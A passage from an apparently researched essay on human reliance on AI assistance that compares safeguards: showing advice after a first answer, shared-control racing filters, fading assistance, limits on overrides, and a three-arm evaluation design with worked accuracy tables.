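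### Advice after a first answer, and prompts to think

One alternative is to show people the AI's advice only after they have recorded their own answer. This could protect an expert's independent judgement, but it could also make novices stick to wrong first answers. Suppose it cuts reliance from 50% to 25%, whether the advice is right or wrong. In the case-sorting example, the expert's loss would shrink from 5 points to 2.5, but the novice's gain would also shrink, from 10 points to 5. A good safeguard has to reduce reliance on wrong advice more than reliance on right advice.

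Laboratory studies suggest that people often keep their first answers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did much worse than the algorithm alone. Asking users to answer before they see the advice could make them neglect good advice even more. It also takes time, and novices would probably lose the most because they need longest to reach an answer.

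Another option is to prompt people to think without telling them the answer. The alerts in the chess experiment did this, and players who had only alerts and feedback learned more than those who could also see the best move. But both groups had the alerts, so the experiment can't show how much the alerts helped. The drawback is that a warning about a difficult case is of little use to a novice who can't solve it. In chess, that meant weaker play during training, and in medicine it could mean a missed diagnosis.

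The chess researchers also suggest making people wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting the number of hints. They didn't test either idea. A delay might help an expert who would otherwise click out of habit, but a novice who needs help would have to wait just as long.

### Smaller corrections in a racing simulator

Shared control can also protect skilled users by changing their commands as little as possible. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built such a system for a racing simulator. It estimates how large a safety margin the car has now, and how large a margin would remain after the driver's command. It then applies the command closest to the driver's that satisfies:

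Margin after the command ≥ γ × current margin

The researchers set γ to 0.7, so if the current margin is 10 units, the system accepts any command that leaves at least 7. If the driver's command would leave only 5, the system adjusts it just enough to leave 7. A conventional safety filter waits until the margin has run out and then takes over completely.

Oh and colleagues assigned 83 drivers to the new filter, a conventional one or no assistance. Drivers with the new filter left the track significantly less often than those without assistance, and did not feel significantly less in control. The new filter intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the conventional one, but its average correction was about 40% smaller.

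This design leaves most of the driver's command in place, which reduces the need for an override. But the average participant had little or no racing experience, and Oh and colleagues did not report results by skill. Expert racers often drive close to the limit on purpose, so the filter could hold them back even when they have the car under control. The filter did not significantly improve lap times, so no clear gain in speed offsets that risk.

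Novices seem to lose little at first, since they get protection from mistakes they might not see coming. But they may learn less. In a final session without assistance, average lap times got worse in both groups that had used a filter and improved in the group that had not. The differences were not significant, so this is only weak evidence that drivers had come to rely on the filters.

### Assistance that fades as people improve

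Fading assistance gives novices a lot of help at first and removes it as they improve. *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 people, who steered a simulated race car while the computer controlled its speed. Each participant drove eight laps without help, then 25 training laps, and after a ten-minute break, another eight laps without help.

One group of drivers trained without help. A second group trained with full help, which largely cancelled the driver's own force on the wheel. A third group got less help as their scores improved, and the help stopped completely before the end of training. The scores below are out of 100.

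| Training | Before | During training | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | about 60 to 70 | 68.0 | 24.5 |
| Full help | 39.2 | about 80 to 95 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | about 80 to 85 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

Drivers with fading help did best afterwards and completed every lap in the final test. They had scored six to ten points higher than the other groups before training, which may explain part of their lead. Measured by improvement instead of final score, their lead was about 13 points. However, by the end of training they scored about ten points lower than the full-help group, a drawback that would matter more on a real road than in a simulator.

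Srivastava and colleagues tried a more targeted method, Proximal State Nudging, with 60 people learning to race or park in a simulator. The system scores situations from 0 to 1 by how much help improves the learner's performance, and steers her towards those with high scores. It then gives her more control there so that she can practise. If the machine's usual weight is 0.8 and a situation scores 0.75, the weight falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

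In racing, learners' unaided lap times improved about five times as much as with ordinary blending, and they had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. In parking, they improved up to seven times as much as with blending. These ratios can look impressive simply because the blended group improved very little. People who practised alone still improved their lap times most, and ordinary blending was safest during parking practice. Novices therefore give up some immediate safety or some speed of learning, depending on the task.

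Neither study included established experts. In principle, fading should protect them, because someone who already drives well would soon have full control. But a system that fades according to assisted scores could overestimate the driver's skill, because its own steering raises those scores. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by lowering the help over time regardless of the score. In everyday use, occasional unaided tests would be a better check.

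### Withholding assistance or the override

The most direct protection is to give the assistant only to people it helps, which in the case-sorting example means only novices. Novices lose nothing unless a test misclassifies them as experts, in which case each misses a ten-point gain in accuracy. Experts lose the AI's correct advice along with its wrong advice. If the expert who is 95% accurate could judge every disagreement perfectly, the 85% accurate AI would have raised her accuracy by more than four points.

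The opposite policy is to keep the assistance and limit overrides by people who override badly. In an analysis of bail decisions described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to judges, but letting it decide every case was not clearly better.

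Limiting overrides would raise novices' accuracy when the AI is much better than they are, but it would give them less practice at making decisions. They would also lose their protection against AI errors on unfamiliar kinds of cases. In court, limiting overrides would also raise the question of whether a defendant is entitled to a human decision, which accuracy alone can't settle.

### A three-arm test

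To find out whether an override is enough, an evaluator should compare three conditions in each skill band: no assistance, assistance with an override, and assistance without one. Many trials include only the first two, so they can't show whether overrides improved or worsened the assisted result. The bail study compared overrides with the algorithm alone, but it had no cases that judges decided without the algorithm.

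When the AI gives advice, testing the condition without an override usually requires no extra participants, because the result is the AI's accuracy on the same cases. When the AI writes drafts, graders can score the unedited text. When the AI shares control with the user, people have to use the system without being able to switch it off or take over, so the evaluator should run this condition in a simulator.

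The table shows expected accuracy in the case-sorting example if people follow the AI in half of all disagreements, whether it is right or wrong.

| Users and AI | No assistance | With an override | Without an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, AI at 85% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Experts, AI at 85% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Novices, AI at 98% | 65% | 81.5% | 98% |
| Experts, AI at 98% | 95% | 96.5% | 98% |

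With the weaker AI, the override raises experts' accuracy by five points, but they are still five points less accurate than with no assistance. A trial that compared only assistance with and without the override would make the override look like a success. With the stronger AI, overriding lowers accuracy for both novices and experts.

An override is enough for experts if they do at least as well with it as unaided, within a margin the evaluator sets in advance. If they do worse, the evaluator should test one of the alternatives as a fourth condition. If experts do better with assistance they can't override than with assistance they can, they may need fewer chances to override it or better information about when to do so. A person and a machine together can also do better than either alone, as happened when people corrected the AI-controlled robot arm.

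The evaluator should record how often each group follows right and wrong advice, how long each override takes and how serious the remaining errors are. Comparing r0 / r1 with the break-even limit then shows whether a loss comes from poor judgement of the advice or from something else, such as distraction. An unaided session weeks or months later can detect a decline in skill.

r0 is hard to measure when the AI is accurate. If 20 experts each judge 50 cases with an AI that is right 98% of the time, only about 20 of their 1,000 decisions will involve wrong advice. The evaluator can include more cases that the AI gets wrong and reweight the results to match its real error rate. But people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so at least one group should see errors at the normal rate.
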